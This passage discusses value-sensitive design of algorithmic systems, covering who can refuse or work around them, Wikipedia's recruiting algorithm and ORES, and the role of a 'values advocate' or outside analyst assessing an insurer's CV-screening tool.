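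According to the 2021 article, many projects have assumed that researchers' practices, organisational policies or the law would ensure that people did the right thing. This assumption is especially risky with AI, because a few designers can affect very many people and quickly change the system through software updates.

People who can refuse a system, or work around it, are in a stronger position. Friedman and Hendry describe a newspaper whose new computer system let editors open reporters' drafts without asking. When the reporters found out, some hid their drafts in files with obscure names. An applicant can reword his CV to suit the tool, but he can avoid it only by giving up the job. His refusal would hardly affect the insurer, which might never learn of it.

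The power to refuse may also explain why WikiProject organisers, and not beginners, shaped Wikipedia's recruiting algorithm. The organisers could have ignored the algorithm's suggestions, so the researchers had good reason to let them send the invitations themselves. Beginners had no comparable influence, and the researchers did not ask them what they needed. Asking might not have made the invitations work any better for beginners.

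Having a say in one part of a system does not give people control over what others build with it. For example, Wikipedia's editors had a say in ORES but could not switch off Patrobot, which was built with ORES.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer propose giving design teams a "values advocate". *Ethics and Values in Design* explains that the advocate would deliberately build values into the design as well as discover them. An advocate at the insurer would be more likely than an outside analyst to be present when managers made decisions. But an advocate whose salary depended on those managers might hesitate to tell them to scrap the tool. Friedman and Hendry accept that a design team may sometimes decide against building something, or recommend going back to an older technology, such as paper ballots in place of unreliable voting machines. The applicants' interests would be safer if the analyst's contract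 allowed her to make such a recommendation and publish it.

Before the first interview, the analyst should write down which decisions are still open, who will make them and what the insurer plans to do. Afterwards she can record what changed. If the insurer announced that it had listened to applicants and abandoned automatic rejection, her notes would show whether the insurer had ever planned that policy.
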